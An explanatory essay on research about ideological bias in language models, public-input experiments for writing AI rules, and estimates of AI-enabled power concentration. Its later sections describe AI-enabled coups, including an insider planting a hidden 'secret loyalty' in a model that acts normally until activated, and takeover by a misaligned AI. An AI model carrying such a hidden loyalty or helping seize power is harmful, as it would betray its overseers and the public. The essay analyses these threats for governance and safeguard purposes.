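Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in up to six languages, instead of asking them opinion questions. The requests were as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. American models working in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured figures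 associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty.

The title of their paper claims more than they measured. They knew each model's company and country but did not survey the creators' opinions, and they say they did not try to identify causes.

### Which results still hold

All of these models are now obsolete, and the 2023 method is hard to repeat exactly. Didenko and colleagues note that companies offering models over the internet rarely reveal the probability of each answer, so most recent researchers record only the answers.

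Atari told IT Brief Australia that his team had found much the same Western lean when it repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten standard survey questions to twelve models of American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. Two models declined too many questions to be usable. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, were all on the side of the world map of values that stresses self-expression over survival, where Western countries tend to be.

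In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, while posing as users from ten countries. Two other AI models rated the advice from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with local survey answers on related questions. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than local opinion, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

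The average gap is not very reliable, because a 3 from an AI judge may not mean the same as a 3 on a rescaled survey question. The differences between countries are more informative. They suggest that the advice varied less between countries than people's opinions do. When users asked whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than local opinion, so the models weren't individualist about everything.

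The finding that models lean liberal is less robust. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered tightly to the left of parliament's centre, as earlier research would predict. Barmettler then asked the leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, and eight of them answered often enough to analyse. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote.

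A bias against any change could explain part of this. Grok voted yes only 3 times out of 48, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones. Memorisation could explain another part, because the results may have been in the models' training text. Centrist parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that had memorised the results would look centrist. Memorisation might therefore account for the shift towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that it can't. It doesn't explain Grok's votes, which matched the popular result only 60% of the time.

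*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing that Swedish voters might ask for before the September 2026 election, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing the request, which produced 148,302 responses. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another. OpenAI's model wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok stood out from the other models on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the other models averaged +0.83.

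Even the neutral requests could ask for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which presupposes an answer. This probably explains why no model mostly argued against any proposal, and it makes the scores a poor measure of the models' leanings. The comparison between Grok and the other models is more reliable because they all received the same requests. However, another AI model classified the responses, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking its classifications against human judgement.

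### Knowing an opinion and adopting it

In 2023, telling a model to answer as a Republican or a Jewish person brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's, and the model still matched some groups better than others. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 101 World Values Survey questions and compared several ways of mentioning a country. The table shows the average gap between the models' answers and those of the people surveyed, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible distance.

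| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country mentioned | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "Predict how a person there would answer" | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Three of the four models did best when they were asked to predict other people's answers. The gaps remain large, partly because a single answer cannot match a population whose members disagree, as in the worked example.

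Two tests from late 2026 fit this pattern. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated what percentage of a group would give each answer. They got the direction of differences between groups right about 79% to 83% of the time. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol, played 640 invented people. None got the direction right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons. The contrast is only suggestive because the questions and populations differed. Still, current models seem to have a good deal of information about what various people think that they don't reflect when they play those people. A company that wanted its chatbot to take account of opinion in Nigeria would probably get better results by having it describe that opinion than by having it play a Nigerian.

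### Text, raters, rules and makers

A slant in a model's answers could come from the text it learned from, the people paid to rate its answers, the company's rules or the makers' own opinions. The makers' opinions could also affect the other three, because the makers choose the text, hire the raters and write the rules.

Atari and colleagues attribute the skew in models' opinions to their training text. People in poorer countries are less likely to use the internet, and English dominates the text that companies collect. The base models of 2023 support this explanation, because models from different companies matched the opinions of similar groups of Americans before any tuning. They also matched people over 65 badly, so the raters used in tuning cannot be the only reason that older people's opinions were poorly represented. Text can also be used to influence models deliberately. Further training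 on Chinese state media makes an open model more positive about China's institutions.

Training text does not explain why tuned models differed from base models. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the opinions of groups similar to the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier system. Those raters were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and hardly any were over 65. But OpenAI had not published who rated the models in the test, so the similarity only suggests that raters influenced the models' opinions. Barmettler cites research in which base models started near the political centre and moved left during tuning, which could be due to the raters, the rules or both.

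The effect of rules is easiest to see when a model refuses to answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums when given a short German summary, but on only 13% when given the full official text. A clumsy filter might produce that pattern, but a political opinion would not. OpenAI's balanced Swedish essays may also reflect a policy of avoiding sides. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the principles in Claude's constitution encourage individualist advice, but GPT-5.4, which Anthropic did not train, was just as individualist.

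The evidence on whether makers' own opinions shape their models is mixed. If makers' backgrounds had a strong influence, Chinese and American models should differ on most subjects. On the Swiss questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference, and in Sweden the models from Anthropic, Google, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek had similar profiles. Models trained on much the same German text could easily end up alike, though Barmettler takes the similarity as evidence against training text as the cause. Buyl and colleagues, however, found clear differences in how Chinese and Western models treat political figures. Companies may intervene only on the few subjects that matter to them or to their government.

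Grok is the best candidate for a model that reflects its makers' opinions. xAI, which makes Grok, also uses a language model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares its account of an Ohio abortion law with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor signed it, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Early research found Grokipedia further to the right than Wikipedia. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence on Grok itself mixed. Some tests place Grok with the left-leaning majority of models, but another found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Even where Grok clearly differs from other models, outsiders can't tell whether the cause is Musk's opinions, xAI's rules or a wish to attract conservative customers.

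A company could separate the causes by tuning copies of one base model with different raters and rules and publishing the results. Until one does, shared training text and similar tuning seem to explain what most models have in common better than the backgrounds of the people in charge do. If so, replacing a few directors would change a model's answers little, while hiring older or more religious raters might change them more. But one determined owner could still make a model lean the way he wanted.

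### Wording and behaviour

A model's survey answers are less stable than people's. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time, regardless of what it said. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the answer options and rewording the prompts, and their main results held.

Nguyen and Ahmad told models to answer as an ordinary human being in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. Changing only the tone moved one small model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map of world values, which is comparable to the distance between countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, a model's answers varied more when the researchers reworded the prompt or simply asked again than the models differed from one another.

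This is a serious problem for the claim that a particular model thinks like a Swede, but less so for the claim that models in general lean Western. If the models are much alike, the differences between them will be small compared with almost any noise, even though the lean they share is real. Didenko and colleagues reach a compatible result with 20 models. Changes of topic, role and format could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed roughly the same. Ranking models by how traditional they are is therefore safer than saying how traditional any one of them is.

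The language of a prompt can also change a model's answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only half. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that a model's political neutral point shifts with the language of the prompt, but that no language produces the same lean on every topic. A Swiss citizen who switches from German to Italian may get different political advice and have no reason to expect it.

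Even a stable answer may not predict what a model will do. Barmettler's referendums are one example, and Didenko and colleagues cite several others. In one comparison of 14 models, the values a model reported on a questionnaire had almost no correlation with those in its written responses to situations (0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement). In another, stated values correlated only weakly with behaviour in a donation task. People are inconsistent too, and someone who favours charity in a poll may give nothing. But a voter who wants to know whether a chatbot will slant a letter to a newspaper would learn more by examining the letters it writes, as Bruinsma and colleagues did, than by examining its answers to a quiz.

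### Should a model match public opinion?

Santurkar and colleagues call their method a probe, not a benchmark to "be indiscriminately optimized". A perfect score would be a strange goal. To get one in the worked example, the model would have to give the first answer 10% of the time and the fourth 40% of the time. A user who asked twice might get opposite advice and could not tell from either answer that people disagree.

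It is also unclear whose average the model should match. Republicans and Democrats disagree about abortion, so no single position can represent both, and American opinion doesn't represent the world's. If the model matched the average opinion in each user's country, a Nigerian woman who asked whether to keep working after her marriage would get the average Nigerian view. She may already know that view and be asking a machine because she disagrees with it. Jeripity Venkata would count individualist advice as a cultural error, but it might be good advice.

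A majority can also be wrong, as Swiss men were when they voted against women's suffrage in 1959. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore judged five older models by how closely their answers resembled the values of WEIRD countries and by whether those answers conflicted with human rights principles. These need separate tests because a model could become less Western by being more tolerant of religious duty or less tolerant of divorced women.

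Buyl and colleagues doubt that any model can be neutral, since people disagree about what neutrality is. They would prefer many models with different, openly stated positions, and rules to stop one or two companies from dominating. But having many companies does not guarantee a range of views. Barmettler found that the leading models agreed with one another on the questionnaire more than politicians within a single party do.

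People's opinions about a subject are also different from how they want a chatbot to handle it. A devout Catholic may oppose abortion and still want a chatbot to explain both sides to her daughter, while an atheist who supports abortion rights may want it to refuse to discuss the subject with children. A poll about abortion wouldn't measure either preference, so a survey would have to ask people what the AI should do.

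## Experiments that ask the public what AI should do

Some AI companies have asked the public how a chatbot should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic then trained a model on the rules they picked. According to DailyAI, the company's policy chief, Jack Clark, wanted a constitution to come from many outsiders, not just from "people who happen to work at a lab in San Francisco".

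### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The organisers also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded many people whom AI would still affect.

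Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on 30 statements before they could add any. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that they thought training could not achieve. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no means of doing so. AI agents can now send emails, so a new exercise would have to let people vote on that proposal.

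If a simple majority had been enough, a large group could have imposed its rules on a small one. Software therefore sorted the participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, almost 90% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74, although fewer people support it overall. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded the rest as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

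Participants largely agreed with each other. On the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points, as when 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass. But the scoring kept the most contested questions out of the constitution. If group A had wanted the chatbot to discuss abortion freely and group B had wanted it to refuse, neither rule would have qualified, and the people training the model would have had to decide.

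### What changed in the model

In Anthropic's training method, an AI compares possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The model then learns to give more answers of that kind. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution and Anthropic's overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality, easily understood answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

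| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (rating) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (rating) | 0 | 22 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The public's rules therefore barely reduced the model's ability and may have made it slightly less harmless.

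The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability. The test uses questions that a model doesn't have enough information to answer and measures whether it falls back on a stereotype. A model that readily answers that it can't tell scores well, so some of the improvement may have come from the public's emphasis on impartiality.

That emphasis affected the opinion scores that Santurkar and colleagues devised. The model trained on Americans' rules scored 2 to 3 points lower with every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, apparently because it more often declined to give an opinion. The lower scores aren't a failure, since the participants had asked for impartiality. The same model could be more forthcoming on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing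 was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

The experiment compared only two documents, so it is weak evidence about who should write them. An Anthropic employee who cared as much about impartiality might have produced a very similar model. The experiment does show that ordinary people can write rules a company can use, which was not obvious beforehand.

Anthropic adopted only part of the public constitution. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei said the company had incorporated some of the changes at the time. One was a principle about respect for disability rights, which Anthropic added in 2024 with Claude 3.

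### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the grants as funding for experiments in democratic ways to govern how AI behaves. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not read the Spec. An AI model used the Spec to rank the same answers, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

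That figure probably makes the Spec look more popular than it is. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, even random rankings would have agreed half the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on earlier human preference data. Its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training, whatever the Spec required.

OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Spec in two ways. An AI searched for patterns in the disagreements and tested new wording, and a researcher read people's explanations. From one conversation, the researcher worked out that participants would want the model to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent. The AI missed this. But no researcher could read the explanations of a million people, so a much larger exercise would have to rely on AI to interpret what the public wants.

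According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI adopted a change on political content for broad audiences, but not participants' preferences on political content tailored to particular people or on erotica for adults. OpenAI argued that people had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political persuasion. This concern is reasonable, because ten million tailored letters might swing an election even though one is harmless. But OpenAI had designed the study around single answers, and it did not go back to ask participants for their views with that risk in mind.

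In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a much larger survey of 51,993 Americans, though it asked about hopes, fears and policy rather than rules for a model. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts were trusted most, at 43%, and 71% of respondents wanted the government to be involved in AI's development and regulation. Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly but did not commit to acting on the answers. It has also asked 81,000 people in 159 countries what they want from AI, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but they were all Claude users, not a sample of the general public.

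### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people reach decisions that have nothing to do with AI. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a program from Google DeepMind that drafts statements a divided group might accept. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. A typical session worked like this:

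1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the program selects the winner of this simulated election. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
3. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
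4. The program drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank those too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The voting method matters because a language model tends to produce several versions of the same idea. Suppose 60% of a town wants a hospital and 40% wants a flood wall. If the program drafted two almost identical hospital statements and each got 30% of first choices, the flood wall would win a vote that counted only first choices. The program instead compares statements two at a time, so either hospital statement would beat the flood wall 60 to 40.

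The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and a promised bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing fairly or including the minority's view.

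People's own opinions also converged. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. But views converged similarly when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general. The AI's advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds and could probably handle much larger groups.

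A group can agree on a mistake, and the program doesn't check facts. Agreement could also come from pressure on the minority. Tessler and colleagues estimated that opinions held by 29% of a group had a weight of 36% in the revised statements, so the statements did reflect minority opinions. But participants' views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. There was no clear sign that the program nudged people to the left, although many tests find that language models lean that way. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42% to 57%, and there was no detectable link between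 the slant of the statements a group saw and how its members' views changed. However, a slight push would be hard to detect in a sample this small, and the same program wrote the statements for every group.

### Helping people decide and deciding for them

The Habermas Machine is at step one on the scale of delegation, because it drafts statements and people judge them. Nobody has to accept its statement, which has no legal force. Under rule by AI, the program would decide whether to build the hospital, with the town's opinions as one input.

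The program already chooses which drafts to show by predicting how each person would vote. A council that found the predictions accurate might stop holding the real vote to save time, and the AI would then make the decision. People would also lose the chance to change their minds, as many did during the experiments.

*Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *AI and Collective Decisions*. An AI interviewed people by voice about their lives and work, and a chart let others explore those experiences alongside each person's predicted support for policies such as a higher minimum wage. In an experiment with 181 people, those who used the chart considered the resulting decisions more legitimate, even though every participant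 saw some decisions go against their stated preferences.

That is good news if the decisions are fair, because a democracy depends on losers accepting the result. But hearing other people's stories had not given anyone more influence over the outcome, so the same tool could make people more content with a decision in which they had no real say.

### Garrison Lovely's objection

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the companies' own exercises give the public no real say. In November 2026 he wrote that the companies ask people how they would adjust AI, "not whether it should exist at all". Because the companies also decide whether and how to use the answers, he considers the process little more than "dressed up 'market research'".

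He is right that the companies kept control. Anthropic took some of the public's suggestions, OpenAI declined some, and neither needed anyone's permission. His comparison with market research is less fair, because both companies published data that outsiders can use against them. For example, Anthropic reported that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make these decisions, which makes it hard for the company to claim public trust.

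Anthropic's survey addressed whether to build the technology a little more directly than Lovely acknowledges. It asked what would best ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, and 27% of people put slowing AI development among their top three answers. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) or putting safety ahead of growth (44%). Someone could favour a slowdown and still rank three other measures higher, so the 27% figure doesn't measure overall support for one. Slowing down is also much milder than refusing to build superintelligence.

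Lovely is confident that no public would vote to build a technology meant to replace its labour. He may be right, since 64% of those surveyed worried about job losses. But 48% named curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and a vote might depend on whether people thought those cures required superintelligence.

These exercises are worth running even if Lovely is right about the larger question. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and somebody has to decide what one should say to a teenager who asks about drugs. It seems better to consult 1,000 people chosen to represent the country than to leave the decision to a few employees. A parliament could also borrow the methods, since a score that requires support from opposing groups would be as useful for drafting a law as for a chatbot's rules.

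### Amodei on representative government

In the February interview, Patel pointed out that people at Anthropic write Claude's constitution and can change it at any time. Amodei described three ways of revising it: Anthropic changes it when a model behaves badly, companies publish different constitutions that people can compare, and society could contribute. For the third, he mentioned the 2023 exercise and a "crazy idea" that "systems of representative government" might have input. For instance, a legislature could require every AI constitution to begin with certain provisions that override the rest.

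But he thought legislation was too slow for this today and a mandatory section would be too rigid. Slowness is a good reason not to have legislators approve every change of wording, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of decisions about basic principles, which ought to change slowly. Patel preferred competition between constitutions, but customers mostly choose a model for its price and abilities. People who are affected by AI without buying it would also have no say.

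Amodei's timing is also a problem. In September he told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratic countries, which would take years. Lovely notes that Amodei has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, that AI could arrive before the joint governance is in place.

### What would make public input binding

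Public advice becomes binding when somebody with power has to act on it. Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016–18 recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, but the ban ended only because parliament put the question to a referendum and about two thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly "without filter" and then rejected several of them. The assembly's members could do nothing about it because they had only his promise.

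An AI company could promise in its corporate charter to adopt whatever an assembly of randomly selected people decided, or to explain publicly within a fixed time why it refused. The promise would mean little unless a court or regulator could enforce it and someone outside the company chose the questions. If the company chose them, it could ask only about matters where it would accept any answer.

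A law could impose the same duty on every company, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that in the United States, regulating the contents of these documents runs into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A legislature might have more success with rules about testing or liability for harm, which don't tell a company what values to write down.

These experiments would not let the public decide how fast to build AI, because if one company stopped at its assembly's request, its competitors could keep going. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. It compares the AI race to a hunt in which the hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but each is tempted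 to leave for a hare. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other country does, and waiting while the other races is worth 0. A country should then expect to do better by waiting if it thinks the chance that the other will also wait is above 60%.

Landemore and Tang argue that countries need a way to verify one another's restraint and a witness they all believe. An assembly might be more believable than inspectors the companies invited. But it would have no power over the US or Chinese government, so its decision would be binding only if both agreed in advance to enforce it.

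Enforcing the public's rules would also require a way to tell whether a model obeys them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely their model followed its constitution. If the public voted for a chatbot that was "as unbiased and objective as possible", a judge would need a test for that before ruling that a company had broken the rule.

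## Estimates of the chance that a few people end up in control

A citizens' assembly can set rules for AI only if somebody can enforce them. If a very small group controlled the most capable AI, it could ignore the assembly, and perhaps the courts and the army too. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter carried *Paths to extreme power concentration*, posted under the username nonplus (2026). The paper estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

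That would be a drastic change, even though power is already very unequal. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a careers advice organisation, notes that the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns 1% of the world's income. The threshold of 25 covers small committees as well as lone dictators. China's Politburo had 24 members when the Communist Party appointed it in 2022, and a committee of that size would count if it controlled everyone's future.

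The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned with the people who control it. It does not include the separate danger of an AI taking power for itself.

The number is mostly judgement. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates, about narrower questions, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones can expose contradictions in someone's thinking, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. Other forecasters are much more pessimistic. The AI Futures Project predicted in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, that the race to build superintelligence would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

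### Heads of government and company leaders

Most of the 23% comes from scenarios involving a head of government. In one of the two most likely, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler already commands the army and the police and can give orders to companies, so the main thing the ruler lacks is the best AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Courts and legislators limit what an elected leader can do with soldiers, and the company has the AI but no right to use force, so each could supply what the other lacks.

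Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about an 8% chance. nonplus puts them this low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in, for example by sending police into a data centre or having the electricity cut off.

This argument is strong today but could weaken. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that armed forces everywhere could come to rely completely on AI for protection against one another's AI. Such a government might need a company's AI to find out what the company was doing. Cotra notes that the top companies are now within a few months of one another, which lets them check one another. But if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at today's pace.

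Specialists disagree about whether company chiefs or heads of state are the greater danger, according to *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours overview. The disagreement affects what governments should do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively favors having a government lead the first project to build human-level AI, because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power and are untested at it. But if heads of state are the greater danger, a government-led project would put the AI under their control.

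### How one input moves the total

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company leader gets into a position to take over and tries, and a 40% chance that the government then fails to stop it. Multiplying the two gives 8%, the same as the estimate for company-only routes. Both inputs are invented, but they show how much depends on the second one:

| Chance that the government fails | Company-only routes | Total |
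|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 17% |
| 40% | 8% | 23% |
| 80% | 16% | 31% |

Someone who shares all of nonplus's other opinions but has little faith in governments would therefore arrive at almost one in three.

The table oversimplifies by holding the remaining 15 points fixed. A government strong enough to stop a company could also take the company's AI for itself. If new powers over AI companies cut the company-only routes to 2% but raised the others from 15% to 20%, the total would fall only from 23% to 22%.

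The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If the first is 80% likely, and the second is then 60% likely, the 23% falls to about 11% (0.8 × 0.6 × 23%). A lower chance of solving alignment would reduce the figure further, but an AI that nobody controls could be worse than control by a few people.

### Why rulers have needed other people

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers hung back, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag legislators out of the chamber. The legislators voted to end martial law within hours, but machines built to obey the president would probably have removed them from the chamber first.

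Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* starts from the point that anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep essential services running, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state could be funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would make a general strike much less effective.

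The report describes three ways this could help someone take power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to the leader rather than the law. Someone inside a company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it worked normally for its customers, including the army, until it was time to help seize power. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use its skills in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking against everybody else. Secret loyalty is the most worrying for a democracy, because a legislature might approve every purchase and still end up with an army that someone else controlled.

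Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) compare a coup of this kind with a takeover by AI. In both, people build superhuman AI that seizes power. In an AI takeover, it does so for itself because it is misaligned, while in a coup it acts for the small group that controls it. They consider the two risks similar in importance, but think coups get much less attention. Better alignment reduces the risk of an AI takeover but does nothing to prevent a coup, since a perfectly obedient AI would be ideal for one.

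### The proposed safeguards

Forethought's report recommends that companies forbid their models to help with coups and let independent teams test whether the models comply. It also recommends that they check models for secret loyalties, and secure them so that no employee can quietly add one or use an unrestricted version. Companies should also tell outsiders what their models can do and share access with several independent institutions, according to the report, so that no small group has the strongest AI to itself.

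The report recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends giving legislatures their own technical experts, and it advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary.

Anthropic has written something like the first rule into Claude's constitution, where it asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But it also asks Claude not to resist retraining, so whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal first. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the outside checks on training. Claude would also have to recognise a coup. Yoon claimed to be protecting South Korea's constitution, and a model that had to judge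 such a claim overnight could mistakenly help a coup or refuse a legitimate order.

Buying from several suppliers would help against a rogue company, but less against a president who could give the same order to all of them. None of these measures would bind an autocrat who rejected them. The only protection against an autocracy taking the lead is for someone else to stay ahead or for everyone to agree to stop. Much of the argument between Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin is about that choice.

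### "Against SURA" and Buterin's reply

In his essay "Against SURA", Alexander uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop building it, whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Plan C is everything else. In the version he wants to keep possible, the companies that care most about alignment build up a lead, pause together when AI becomes really dangerous, and use the time to make it safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stopped today, they would have no lead to use this way.

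Whether a campaign for unilateral stopping helps can depend on a small difference in how much it harms Plan C, as some invented numbers show. Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and always works, and Plan C works 40% of the time when Plan A fails. The chance of a good outcome is then 46%. If the campaign doubled the chance of Plan A but cut Plan C's success rate to 30%, the chance of a good outcome would fall to 44%. If it cut that rate only to 35%, the chance would rise to 48%. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's best point, but he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C.

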